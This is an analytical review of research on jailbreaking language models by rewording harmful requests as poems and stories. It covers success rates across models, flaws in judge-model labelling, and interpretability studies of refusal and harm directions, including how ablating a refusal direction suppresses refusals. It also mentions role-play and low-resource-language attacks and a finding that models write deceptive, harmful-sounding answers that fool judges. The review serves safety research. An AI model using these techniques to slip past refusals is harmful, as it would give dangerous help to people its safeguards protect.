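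If a model answers 40 texts once each, its rate must be a multiple of 2.5 per cent, but some models have rates of 94, 89 and 86 per cent, which are too far from any such multiple to be explained by rounding. Perhaps the models answered some texts more than once, or some answers were left out of the count. The researchers do not explain. For Claude Opus 4.1 they list 43 per cent safe answers and 47 per cent unsafe ones. This leaves out a tenth of the answers and is probably a misprint.

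The researchers describe the rise from 62 per cent with poems to 71.3 with stories as an escalation. Leaving out the one model that was new in January barely changes the figure for stories. But the stories contain different requests from the poems, in different proportions, and they also give the model an analytical task, as the rewritten prompts in the 31-model test do. Stories may disguise a request better than poems, or the stories may contain requests that models answer more readily anyway. On manipulation, the rate was 95 per cent with stories and 44 with curated poems, while on weapons it was nearly the same, at 52 and 53. The researchers suggest that manipulation blends into a story more easily than technical instructions do, and that developers train models harder on weapons. Both are plausible, but only three of the poems were about manipulation, which is a weak basis for comparison.

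### The same models in every test

Five models appear under the same name in the poetry study, the story study and the results that Galisai and colleagues reported for 31 models. The table gives their attack success rates in per cent. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 may also appear in all three, but their names differ slightly in the later results, so those may be different versions.

| Model | Baseline prompts | Generated poems | Curated poems | 31-model test | Stories |
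|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 10 | 25.5 | 33 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.8 | 8.9 | 50 | 55.6 | 57 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 23.3 | 65 | 59.5 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1 | 43.4 | 70 | 63.6 | 88 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5 | 49.6 | 70 | 61.5 | 94 |

Any one model's rate of unsafe answers varies widely with the style of the request. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to fewer than one in 100 generated poems but to one in three stories. The poem results alone would have suggested that it was practically immune to changes of style, which the story results disproved within two months. A failure rate for "reworded requests" therefore means little without specifying which requests and which rewording.

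The order of the models is much steadier. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate in every test with reworded prompts, followed by GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-OSS 20B and the two Llama models. Only the Llama models changed places, and they were never more than about six points apart. The prompts in these tests differ in subject, form and author, yet a model that resists one kind better than other models do tends to resist the other kinds better too. The way a company builds or trains its models seems to give them some protection that carries over from one style to the next, though it is far from complete.

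The models ranked differently on the baseline prompts, where GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-5 nano tied for the lowest attack success rate of all 25 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher rate. But half of the curated poems and more than half of the stories got past GPT-OSS 120B.

Five models is a small sample, and three of them rank in the middle of the field. But the wider comparison between poems and stories supports the same conclusion. The eight models that did best on stories include all seven that did best on generated poems, plus xAI's Grok 4.

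### Whether smaller models resist better

Bisconti and colleagues report that the poems worked less often on smaller models than on larger ones from the same company, a pattern they call a "scale paradox". Their main example is the GPT-5 family, where the curated poems succeeded 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5, 5 per cent on GPT-5 mini and 0 per cent on GPT-5 nano. They see similar trends in the Claude and Grok families.

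Those three GPT-5 rates come from two, one and zero unsafe answers, too few to prove anything by themselves. The generated poems support the claim for this family, with rates of 6.1, 3.7 and 1.5 per cent from about 1,200 answers each. The Claude results support it only in part. Haiku, the smallest model, had the lowest rate, but Opus had a lower rate than the mid-sized Sonnet on both sets of poems. The Grok results contradict the claim, because the lighter Grok 4 Fast did worse than Grok 4 on the curated poems and no better on the generated ones.

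The researchers did not analyse the other model families. The table compares a larger and a smaller model from each company that has a suitable pair, and includes two pairs from OpenAI. Companies do not publish the size of every model, so the order of some pairs is based on how the company markets them. Each cell shows the larger model's rate first and the smaller model's second, in per cent.

| Larger and smaller model | Curated poems | Generated poems | Stories |
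|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 nano | 10, 0 | 6.1, 1.5 | 43, 38 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-OSS 20B | 50, 65 | 8.9, 23.3 | 57, 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35, 10 | 5.5, 0.6 | 47, 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100, 75 | 66.7, 64.8 | 86, 84 |
| Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast | 35, 45 | 34.4, 35.6 | 44, 61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout | 70, 70 | 43.4, 49.6 | 88, 94 |
| Mistral Large, Mistral Small | 85, 80 | 69.4, 65.5 | 89, 82 |
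| Qwen3 Max, Qwen3 32B | 90, 70 | 55.4, 69.1 | 94, 88 |

The smaller model did better in 14 of the 24 comparisons and worse in nine, with one tie. Several of the differences are only a point or two. On the generated poems, where the rates are most precise, the smaller model did better in four comparisons and worse in four. That is about what one would expect if size had no consistent effect.

The lab's own later results also weaken the claim. In the story study, large models averaged 71.8 per cent, mid-sized ones 72.3 and small ones 66.4, and the researchers concluded that size made no substantial difference. In the 31-model test, smaller models did better in some families and worse in others.

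Other researchers have found no simple rule either. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), which tested only small models, found a correlation of 0.11 between size and average attack success, on a scale from −1 to 1, which is close to none. For two attacks that use meaningful text, however, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.50, so larger models tended to be more vulnerable. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* the correlation was −0.64, so larger models tended to be safer, but with only seven models this could be chance. In that study, the failure rate was 30.8 per cent for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 18.4 per cent for one with 8 billion, and 62 per cent for a Mistral model with 7 billion.

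Bisconti and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their paradox, and say that both need checking. A small model may not understand a metaphor well enough to see what the poem is asking for, or it may refuse any prompt that looks strange. The study of small models gives some support to the first explanation, since its researchers also think that larger models fall for meaningful attacks because they understand them better. The first explanation implies that a model will become less safe as it becomes more capable, and the second that it will also refuse harmless prompts that look strange. The attack success rate can't show which is right, because a refusal and a harmless misreading both count as safe.

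Comparing GPT-OSS 120B with GPT-OSS 20B is the best available check on the claim, because they belong to the same series and their sizes are public, at roughly 120 and 20 billion parameters. The smaller model had the higher rate on the baseline prompts, both sets of poems, the stories and the 31-model test.

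## How far the success rates can be trusted

The success rates in the poetry study and the 31-model test depend on the accuracy of the judge models' labels. If the judges labeled too many answers unsafe, the rates are too high. Even if the labels are correct, the rates could mislead, because an answer may count as unsafe without being useful to a criminal, and the researchers may have changed more than the style of the requests.

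### The judges and their instructions

In the poetry study, as in the 31-model test, all three judges (GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking) were also among the models tested. A judge that was lenient towards its own answers would appear safer. The results for the generated poems hint at this, since each judge had a lower rate than the other open-weight models from its company. Kimi K2 Thinking's rate, for example, was 39 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for Kimi K2. But DeepSeek R1 had a higher rate than the other two DeepSeek models on baseline prompts, and each judge had only one vote in three, so any favouritism probably had little effect on the overall rates.

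The instructions to the judges matter more. The ones Galisai and colleagues printed for the 31-model test include the model's answer but not the request, so a judge cannot tell whether the answer does what the user wanted. A general account of how a disease spreads could be a school lesson or help with an attack, depending on the question, and a judge who hasn't seen the question may count a harmless answer as harmful. A judge may also miss a harmful answer written in the language of a tale, because it doesn't know what the tale stands for.

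The instructions also require judges to label an answer unsafe whenever they are uncertain, which can only push the rates up. An answer counts as safe only if it meets every condition on a list, including that it refuses, at least implicitly. But the rewritten prompts ask for scholarly analysis, and a model might supply it without detecting the harmful request. Such an answer neither refuses nor gives dangerous information, so it fits neither the definition of safe nor that of unsafe, and a judge in doubt has to call it unsafe. Blunt requests seldom produce answers like that, so the rule probably raises the rate for rewritten prompts more than the rate for baseline prompts and exaggerates the gap between them.

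Human reviewers were supposed to check answers that had no majority label or that a judge had flagged as uncertain. But three judges choosing between two labels always produce a majority, and the required reply format gave them no way to flag uncertainty. Few answers can have reached human reviewers this way, and the researchers do not report how many did.

### The human check

For the poetry study, Bisconti and colleagues did compare their judges with people. Five annotators provided 2,100 labels for 600 answers, which the researchers chose to represent the different models, kinds of harm and types of prompt. They report "strong agreement" between the annotators and the judges but give no figure. In the introduction, they say the sample was 5 per cent of all answers, which would be about 3,000, but 600 out of 60,000 is 1 per cent.

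Even a high figure for agreement could be misleading, because most of the answers are refusals or otherwise easy to label. Suppose the judges call 150 of the 600 answers unsafe, and the annotators accept all 450 safe labels but only 90 of the unsafe ones. They agree on 540 answers, or 90 per cent, yet 40 per cent of the unsafe labels are wrong. The judges' precision, the share of their unsafe labels that people confirm, is more useful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), which compared judges with human labels on 596 answers, recommends that researchers report precision, correct their success rates for it, and also report recall, the share of truly unsafe answers that the judges label unsafe. Bisconti and colleagues could calculate both measures from the labels they already have.

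The researchers argue that their rates "likely represent a lower bound". In the same passage, they note that judge models tend to report too many unsafe answers, which would make the rates too high, but add that their own evaluation was deliberately conservative. That would support a lower bound only if "conservative" means that their judges did not count doubtful answers as unsafe. In the 31-model test, it meant that doubtful answers were counted as unsafe.

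The researchers argue that their judging was strict because their baseline rate is lower than the one MLCommons reported, but MLCommons may have tested less safe models. Models also refuse most blunt requests outright, so a low baseline rate shows little about how the judges treat the less clear-cut answers that poems produce. The success rates are more plausibly a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve, since the researchers allowed only one attempt and did not adapt the prompts to each model.

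The most thorough human check is in the May 2026 study of Qwen3-14B. Sorokoletova and colleagues used the same three judges as in the poetry study and write that people then validated all the labels. After that review, 46.9 per cent of answers to generated poems were unsafe, against 10.4 per cent of answers to plain prose. They do not report how many labels the reviewers changed, but for this one model the gap apparently remained large after human review.

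### What other research has found about judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit by researchers in Munich and Montreal, gives the strongest reason to doubt the success rates. The researchers used five kinds of attack, with 100 harmful requests, on four open-weight models. They then collected human labels for 6,642 answers that a judge model had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 (22 per cent) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages printed beside the harmful and harmless counts, but its description of the scores fits the counts.) The researchers also tried four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, these judges were right a little more than half the time, which is slightly better than guessing.

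Combining the judges' verdicts did not solve the problem. For some requests, nearly all the judges agreed and were still usually wrong, apparently because they share the same weaknesses. A majority vote of three judges, as in Icaro Lab's studies, is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems.

There are good reasons to expect Icaro Lab's judges to do better than this. The audit's judges were specialised safety models, one of them with 13 billion parameters, while the lab used much larger general models. The audit also left out every answer that the first judge had rated safe, including the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. One of the attacks tries each request up to 10,000 times. Over that many attempts, a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms, enough to make a failed attack look successful. Icaro Lab's researchers sent each prompt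 once, so errors could not build up this way. The audit included no poems, and nobody has published a comparable check of judges on answers to verse.

The audit corrects a success rate for false alarms with a simple formula:

corrected rate = reported rate × precision

If people confirmed four in five of the unsafe labels, the success rate for generated poems would fall from 43 to 34 per cent, and the rate for rewritten prompts in the 31-model test would fall from 55 to 44 per cent. This calculation does not count unsafe answers that the judges missed, which would raise the rates again.

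The lab's main finding would hold even if the judges made many errors. If every unsafe label on a baseline prompt were correct, people would have to reject 81 per cent of the unsafe labels on generated poems before verse did no better than prose. For the 31-model test, they would have to reject 93 per cent. Errors on that scale are possible, since people rejected 78 per cent of the flagged answers in the audit, but here they would have to fall almost entirely on the reworded requests. That is unlikely, and the human review of Qwen3-14B's answers makes it even less likely. Judge error probably inflates the success rates but doesn't explain most of the rise.

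Comparisons between models are less reliable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an attack on two older Claude models that researchers scored in two ways. A judge based on fixed rules gave success rates of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge the rates were 64 and 36 per cent, so Haiku went from looking safer than Sonnet to looking much less safe. In the 31-model test, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Plus are 16 percentage points apart, and a different set of judges could plausibly reverse their order. The choice of judges is much less likely to account for the 72-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

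*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports that a success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack, although its experiments covered only smaller models. It proposes replacing the judge's single verdict with several simpler tasks, designed to avoid false alarms even if the judge then misses some successful jailbreaks. Galisai and colleagues made the opposite choice by telling their judges to mark doubtful cases as unsafe.

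### Complying and actually helping

A jailbreak can stop a model from refusing a harmful request and still produce an answer that is vague, wrong or otherwise useless. Souly and colleagues studied these "empty jailbreaks" in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). Their scoring method, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal zero and grades any other answer by how specific and convincing it is. They also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse.

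Galisai and colleagues describe StrongREJECT as the state of the art, yet they used their own binary label, which treats a half-hearted reply the same as a complete set of instructions. The poetry study defines "unsafe" even more broadly, to include any answer that goes along with a harmful request, even without technical detail. The judges' instructions in the 31-model test put more weight on useful detail, but a language model can't confirm that a chemical procedure would work by reading an answer. Neither study mentions specialists checking the answers for accuracy.

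For some subjects, such as defamation, complying with the request is enough to cause harm. Instructions for a weapon, however, are dangerous only if they are correct, reasonably complete and more useful than what the person could find elsewhere. The rates for weapons, 45 per cent with generated poems and 57 per cent in the 31-model test, are therefore among the hardest to interpret.

Earlier research reviewed in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that useless answers are common. Studies from 2024 and 2025 found that many supposed jailbreaks produced invented or impractical instructions. Panfilov and colleagues (2025) found that models sometimes write deceptive answers that sound harmful and fool the judges. The audit's human labels don't settle how common useless answers are, because labellers could count an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its code would not run.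 The share of flagged answers that would have helped anyone could well be below 22 per cent.

The labels for Qwen3-14B may be even weaker evidence of usefulness. Sorokoletova and colleagues fixed the generated text at 50 tokens, roughly 40 words, to save memory. If the judges and human reviewers read only those words, the labels show that the model began to comply but reveal little about what it would have provided next.

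Compliance is still worth measuring because developers train models to refuse these requests, and a model that answers one has failed to refuse even if the answer is poor. But an attack success rate of 55 per cent does not mean that 55 per cent of would-be criminals would get working instructions.

### Whether only the style changed

Researchers can attribute the extra unsafe answers to style only if they keep everything else about the requests the same. Bisconti and colleagues tried to do this by pairing poems with prose requests that matched in meaning, but they published no prose results for the 20 curated poems. Their study therefore contains no evidence that models refused those 20 requests in prose, though readers have sometimes assumed that it does. For example, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (Queiroz, 2025), a critique from the Federal University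 of Juiz de Fora in Brazil, reports that models readily refused the same requests in prose.

A small part of the Qwen3-14B study comes closest to the missing control. Sorokoletova and colleagues sent the model 20 poems and 20 matching prose requests. People labelled seven of the answers to the poems and six of the answers to the prose as unsafe. The pairs cover the same four systemic risks as the curated poems, but the researchers do not say whether these are the same poems.

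The observed difference between verse and prose here is only five percentage points, but the sample is too small to prove that verse makes almost no difference. The true difference could lie anywhere from about 23 points in favour of prose to 32 in favour of verse. Even the top of that range is slightly below the 36-point gap in the large set of AILuminate requests and generated poems, so the two sets probably do differ.

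Much of the contrast comes from the prose requests. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 30 per cent of them in the small set and 10.4 per cent in the large one. If its true rate were 10.4 per cent in both, the chance of six or more unsafe answers out of 20 would be only about 1.4 per cent. The prose requests in the small set may be less blunt than AILuminate's, or less like those in the model's training data. Verse would then add less, because the prose versions already draw unsafe answers fairly often. If the 20 curated poems are based on similar requests, a good part of their 62 per cent success rate might have occurred with prose as well.

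The large set has its own weakness. According to Sorokoletova and colleagues, the step in which DeepSeek R1 turned AILuminate's requests into verse also called for practical guidance, which some of the original requests may not have included. Someone who wants a defamatory article written, for instance, is not asking how to do something. A poem that adds a request for guidance changes the original request and is more likely to produce an answer that judges label unsafe.

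Bisconti and colleagues describe the rewriting for the 2025 study as faithful, and they did not allow DeepSeek R1 to add to the harmful content. They also required each poem to stay in its category of harm, but a poem could do that and still contain a new request. Both studies used the same model and the same source of requests, though the rewriting step may have differed.

The poems in the Qwen3-14B study were also 3.3 times as long as the prose on average. A proper control would be a plain prose version of each request, written by the same model at the same length and with the same call for practical guidance. If models refused those versions but answered the poems, the difference would be due to the style. Neither the poetry study nor the 31-model test includes such a control. The call for guidance is unlikely to explain the whole rise in success rates, since models usually refuse plain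 requests for help with serious crimes. It could explain some of the rise, but the published results do not show how much.

### Criticism and the lack of replication

By the end of November 2025, David Gerard had dismissed the poetry study on the site Pivot to AI as marketing produced with chatbots. Queiroz, who cites Gerard's article, argued more specifically in December that the method is partly circular, because language models wrote the 1,200 generated poems and were also the main judges of the answers. This objection is serious for the judging but weaker for the poems, because the researchers wanted to know whether verse works without a human poet, which they could only test with machine-written poems.

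Queiroz also objects that the researchers did not vary metre, rhyme and figures of speech separately, so they could not tell which of them mattered. They admit this in the paper, and the lab took up the question in its May 2026 study. The paper has tables of results by model and by kind of risk, so another complaint, that it lacks such detail, is mistaken.

In December 2025 the study was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, and Queiroz noted that it had not been independently replicated. No other group appears to have published a repeat of the poem experiments or the 31-model test since then. Sorokoletova and colleagues cite work by other groups in which models answered harmful requests written in code, in less widely used languages or in scientific language. Those results make it more plausible that rewording weakens refusals, but they don't confirm any of Icaro Lab's rates.

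### The withheld poems

Nobody outside the lab can repeat the test of the curated poems exactly, because the researchers have not published the poems. They cited safety, as DW also reported, and printed one harmless poem to illustrate the form. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that they should release their data in his November 2025 blog post, *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*.

The researchers had a reasonable case for withholding the poems. Some of them ask for help with weapons, and anyone could have pasted them into a chatbot the day they were published.

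But secrecy makes the 62 per cent very hard to check. Other researchers can't see whether each poem asks for what its label says, and they can't supply the missing control by putting the same request into prose. They also can't test whether newer models still answer these poems. They have to rely on the lab for all of this or write their own poems. Writing their own is practical, because AILuminate is public and the lab deliberately chose judge models that anyone can run, but a different result could simply mean that the poems were different.

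The paper also omits the judges' precision on the 600 answers that people labelled and the rate of unsafe answers to plain versions of the 20 poems. Neither figure would help an attacker, so safety doesn't explain these omissions.

The lab published prompts from the 31-model test, but a month later it declined to release a ready-made set of attacks with the Qwen3-14B study because of the risk of misuse. The 31-model test is therefore the easiest for outsiders to check. They could collect new answers to the published prompts, have people read a few hundred of the answers alongside the original requests, and calculate the precision that Galisai and colleagues left out.

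## Why wording changes whether a model refuses

The usual explanation for results like Icaro Lab's predates the lab's studies. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two ways in which refusal training can fail and tested them on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which were among the best models of the time. The companies have since replaced both models, but Icaro Lab's researchers still use the two ideas to explain their results with poems and stories.

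### Two explanations from 2023

Refusal training uses a much smaller and narrower set of examples than a model's first training on general text. As a result, the model can follow many kinds of request that refusal training never covered, but its tendency to refuse may not carry over to them. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation.

Their other explanation, competing objectives, concerns requests that safety training may well have covered. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These aims rarely conflict, but a prompt can make them conflict, so that the model can refuse only by breaking off a task that the rest of its training strongly favours. Sometimes the model's training to complete the task outweighs its training to avoid harm.

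Wei and colleagues used the two ideas to design new attacks, which succeeded on more than 96 per cent of the prompts they tried, including all 32 taken from the companies' own safety testing. This suggests that the ideas predict well where refusals will fail, but it is weaker evidence about what happens inside a model when they do.

They also argued that larger models would not solve the problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train a model to do, whatever its size, and a more capable model understands more kinds of requests, including some that its refusal training may have missed. Icaro Lab's comparisons of larger and smaller models show no consistent pattern, so they don't settle whether larger models help.

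In the story study, Bisconti and colleagues attribute the success of the poems mainly to mismatched generalisation. They argue that verse is common in the text models first learn from but rare in refusal training. They attribute the success of the stories to competing objectives as well, because those prompts also give the model an analytical task that looks legitimate. They concede that both mechanisms probably operate in both the poems and the stories. The same reasoning would extend to the 31-model test, whose prompts also include an analytical task.

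This account fits the results for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which did well on the generated poems but much worse on the stories. If the two companies trained their models on more varied wording, that would have reduced mismatched generalisation without removing the conflict between objectives. The comparison is only rough, though, because the poems and the stories contain different requests.

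Companies do not publish all their refusal training, so outsiders can't check whether it includes much verse. They infer that it doesn't because models answer requests written as poems, but that is the behavior they are trying to explain. Used this way, the explanation can fit almost any result after the fact. Looking inside a model offers a more independent test.

### What attention showed in one model

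To find out which properties of verse matter, Sorokoletova and colleagues first edited the prompts they gave to Qwen3-14B. They listed poetic devices covering sound, word choice, sentence structure, rhyme, metre, stanza form and imagery. They then removed each device from poems that had drawn unsafe answers and added it to prose requests that had drawn safe ones, using 30 poem-prose pairs for each test.

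On average, a single device changed the outcome in about 16 per cent of cases in either direction. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 unsafe answers into safe ones, and adding it turned 7 of 30 safe answers into unsafe ones. The researchers attributed those seven to vocabulary changes that came with the rhyme. In their tests, vocabulary affected refusals more consistently than any formal feature of verse. They conclude that no single device is necessary or sufficient, and that many small departures from ordinary wording add up.

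The negative half of that conclusion is better supported. With 30 cases, a result of 5 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6 to 35 per cent, but even 35 per cent falls well short of explaining the whole effect. The claim that departures add up relies more on worked examples. In one, the model kept answering until the researchers had removed nearly every device. The 16 per cent is also hard to interpret because the researchers chose poems that had already drawn unsafe answers. Editing such a poem can only leave the answer unsafe or make it safe, so some answers would change even if the edits had no systematic effect. A set of neutral rewrites that kept every device would show how many, but the researchers do not report one.

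They then studied attention. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before it produces each new token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, and tokens with larger weights have more influence on what comes next. Qwen3-14B calculates 1,600 sets of these weights for every new token, because it has 40 layers with 40 "attention heads" in each.

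The researchers recorded the attention weights over the first 50 tokens of each answer, about 600 gigabytes of data in all, and reduced each record to 72 numbers. Each number is the average attention from one of four groups of layers to one of six kinds of text in the prompt, such as figurative language or punctuation, during one of three stretches of the answer.

To find out what those numbers reveal, they used a linear probe, which is a very simple classifier. It multiplies each number by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above or below zero:

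score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₇₂*x*₇₂ + *b*

Here the *x*s are the 72 numbers for one prompt, and a computer finds the coefficients *w* and the constant *b* that work best on one part of the data. The researchers then test the probe on prompts that were not used to fit it. If a rule this simple succeeds, the numbers must contain the information in a plain form.

The probe distinguished verse from prose with 98.5 per cent accuracy. Separate probes that predicted whether the answer would be unsafe were right only 65.8 per cent of the time for poems and 67.3 per cent for prose. Always guessing "safe" would be right for 53 per cent of the poems and half of the prose requests, which the researchers had balanced between safe and unsafe answers. More complicated classifiers did little better.

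The first result counts against the idea that poems succeed because the model fails to notice that they are verse. But the poems were much longer than the prose, which weakens this evidence. Each set of attention weights adds up to one, so every word in a longer prompt gets a smaller share, and the probe may partly have detected length. Still, these models write verse on request, so it would be surprising if they couldn't tell it from prose.

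The figure of 66 per cent is harder to interpret. The researchers recorded attention while the model was writing its answer, when it was already refusing or complying, and a person who read the same 50 tokens could often tell which. The low score may therefore mean that the 72 numbers leave out most of the relevant information. Sorokoletova and colleagues suspect that the decision to refuse depends largely on parts of the model other than attention.

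They also conclude that the model processes literary style largely independently of detecting harmful content. Their data can't establish this, because every request in the study is harmful. To find out whether a model detects the harm in a poem, researchers would have to compare harmful poems with harmless ones.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. They studied one model with 14 billion parameters and switched off the mode in which it reasons before answering. A probe also can show only that a pattern of attention accompanies verse, not that the pattern makes the model comply. As a next step, they propose looking for an internal pattern that represents verse, weakening it, and checking whether the model refuses more often. Other groups have already run experiments of this kind on refusal itself.

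### How models represent harm and refusal

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in space. They collect these points for many requests that the model refuses and many that it answers, average each group, and subtract:

refusal direction = average for refused requests − average for answered requests

Work by Arditi and colleagues in 2024 suggested that this direction alone controls whether a model refuses. They showed that removing it from a model's internal states suppresses refusals of harmful requests, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

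In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer, in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions were clearly different. In one model, the similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the main difference was how it phrased its refusals. Removing the direction for one kind usually left most refusals intact, but removing a direction calculated from all 11 kinds together eliminated about 70 to 87 per cent of them.

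Joad and colleagues infer that the different kinds of refusal share a common core. They also cite a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues, in which several independent directions could each control refusal. If larger models also have a common core, a rewording that weakened it would weaken refusals on many subjects at once. That would help explain why the lab's averages differed only moderately between kinds of harm.

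A model that complies with a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and complied anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined three open-weight models at two points in the prompt. At the end of the user's request, the internal state mainly reflected whether the request was harmful. At the last marker before the answer, it mainly reflected whether the model would refuse. In one of the models, the directions for harm and refusal had a similarity of only about 0.1.

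To test causation, they took harmless requests and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model would reply with a word of agreement if it considered the request harmful, and with "No" otherwise. When they pushed the model along the harm direction, its reply changed from "No" to agreement. When they pushed it along the refusal direction, it generally still replied "No". The harm direction changes how the model assesses a request, while the refusal direction mostly changes how readily it declines.

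Zhao and colleagues then looked at prompts that had already got past the models. Where attackers had added optimised strings of text or inserted the request into a fixed template, the models still registered harm in at least 91 per cent of the successful prompts in five of six comparisons. Where attackers had reworded the request to make it persuasive, the share was only 42 per cent for Llama 2, 65 per cent for Llama 3 and 75 per cent for Qwen2. Of these methods, persuasive rewording is the closest to Icaro Lab's, because it changes the request itself. It apparently sometimes works by hiding the harm from the model and sometimes works even though the model registers the harm.

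A study of role-play gives stronger evidence that a model can register harm without acting on it. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested four models, including Qwen3-14B, on pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic. In three of the models, they could compare cases where role-play overturned a refusal with cases where it didn't. When role-play overturned the refusal, the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests kept 75 to 80 per cent of its usual strength at the request, but only 9 to 14 per cent where the answer begins. When the model still refused, 26 to 30 per cent remained where the answer begins.

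Chowdhury and colleagues also brought refusals back by restoring the lost difference, and in the best settings the model refused every time. They designed and tested this repair on the same requests, so the perfect score probably overstates how well it works. They tested related edits on new requests, and these also restored many refusals, but one raised refusals of harmless requests by 34 percentage points in a Llama model and 87 in a Gemma model. The experiments show that the internal state just before the answer influences refusal, but they don't isolate a component that causes refusals only of harmful requests.

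*HARC* (2026) roughly locates the gap. In its main Llama model, the directions for harm and refusal are close together in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late layers. The general pattern recurs in five model families.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied what information a model's decision to refuse depends on, in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. The study mainly used OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish versions from every stage of training. The model's representation of moral content formed during the first stage, when it learns from general text, and persisted through all later training. The refusal direction was largely new, with a similarity of only 0.155 to its closest precursor. Removing it ended the model's refusals in the test but barely affected its moral judgements. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the internal state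 between matched requests, refusal responded mainly to a narrow signal of harm, while moral judgement responded to a much wider range of content.

This comes close to explaining how mismatched generalisation happens. A model could understand a request thoroughly, and even judge it to be wrong, while the narrow signal that triggers refusal stayed weak. But the swapping test gave a clear result only for OLMo-3. In a Llama model, refusal seemed to draw on broader moral content, and the result for a Qwen model was inconclusive. Researchers also disagree about whether refusal training creates the refusal direction. Joad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues that found substantial refusal in models before any refusal training, which suggests that the training strengthens something already there.

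Models' answers also show that they sometimes recognise a request as wrong and still help with it. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) describes a test of eight models with requests for help with research misconduct. The models refused 52 per cent of the requests in their original form. When the researchers asked instead whether the same action would be acceptable, the figure rose to 88 per cent. The models recognised at least 94 per cent of the reworded requests as misconduct, and the researchers write that the models had recognised the originals too.

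### The same gap between languages

Translation is a useful comparison with verse because it is also meant to change a request's form but keep its meaning. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) gave three open-weight models 385 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart, in 18 languages. With plain translations, Llama 3.1 8B complied with about 8 per cent of the harmful requests in the languages best represented in training data and more than 70 per cent in those less well represented.

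Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that a refusal direction taken from English also works in other languages, which means that languages can share one refusal mechanism. Ifebi and colleagues built on this finding, and in their tests the mechanism stayed intact but often did not receive a strong enough signal. In languages with a moderate amount of training data, a probe could still separate harmful from harmless requests well, even where the model complied. In some of the languages with the least data, the probe did little better than guessing, so the model apparently no longer represented the harm. Most cases were mixed, with harm still represented but the refusal signal too weak to trigger a refusal.

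*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar division in another multilingual model. The model detects harm in middle layers that languages share, and produces the refusal in later layers, along a direction almost unrelated to the one for harm. Such a model can detect harm about equally well in two languages and still refuse much more often in one.

Verse could fail in either of these ways, but probably not equally often. A model with a poor grasp of a language may not understand what the user wants. That is less likely with poems in English or Italian, since the models often gave answers that judges considered harmful. Figurative wording might still hide the harm while leaving the task clear. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, because the internal signal of harm in four families of models remained stable when researchers paraphrased the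 requests. But a paraphrase changes a request much less than turning it into a poem does.

### Rival explanations for the poems

The research on role-play and languages makes it plausible that models often detect the harm in a poem and answer anyway. The research on persuasion makes it equally plausible that some poems weaken the harm signal itself. Nobody has published a measurement that would show which explanation is right for verse. Researchers would need to compare harmful and harmless poems on the same topics, measuring the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal where the answer begins. Chowdhury and colleagues have already used the necessary tools on Qwen3-14B. This matters because a defence that relies on a model's internal harm signal can work only if the signal is there.

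A more mundane explanation is that the lab's rewriting changed what some of the requests asked for. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested one such change on 265 requests for usable content that models had refused. When asked instead to explain the same topics, the models consistently answered 263 of the new requests, compared with about 29 expected if the change had made no difference. Refusals evidently depend on what the user asks for as well as on the subject. But if a poem asks more explicitly for practical help, a model should, if anything, be more likely to refuse.

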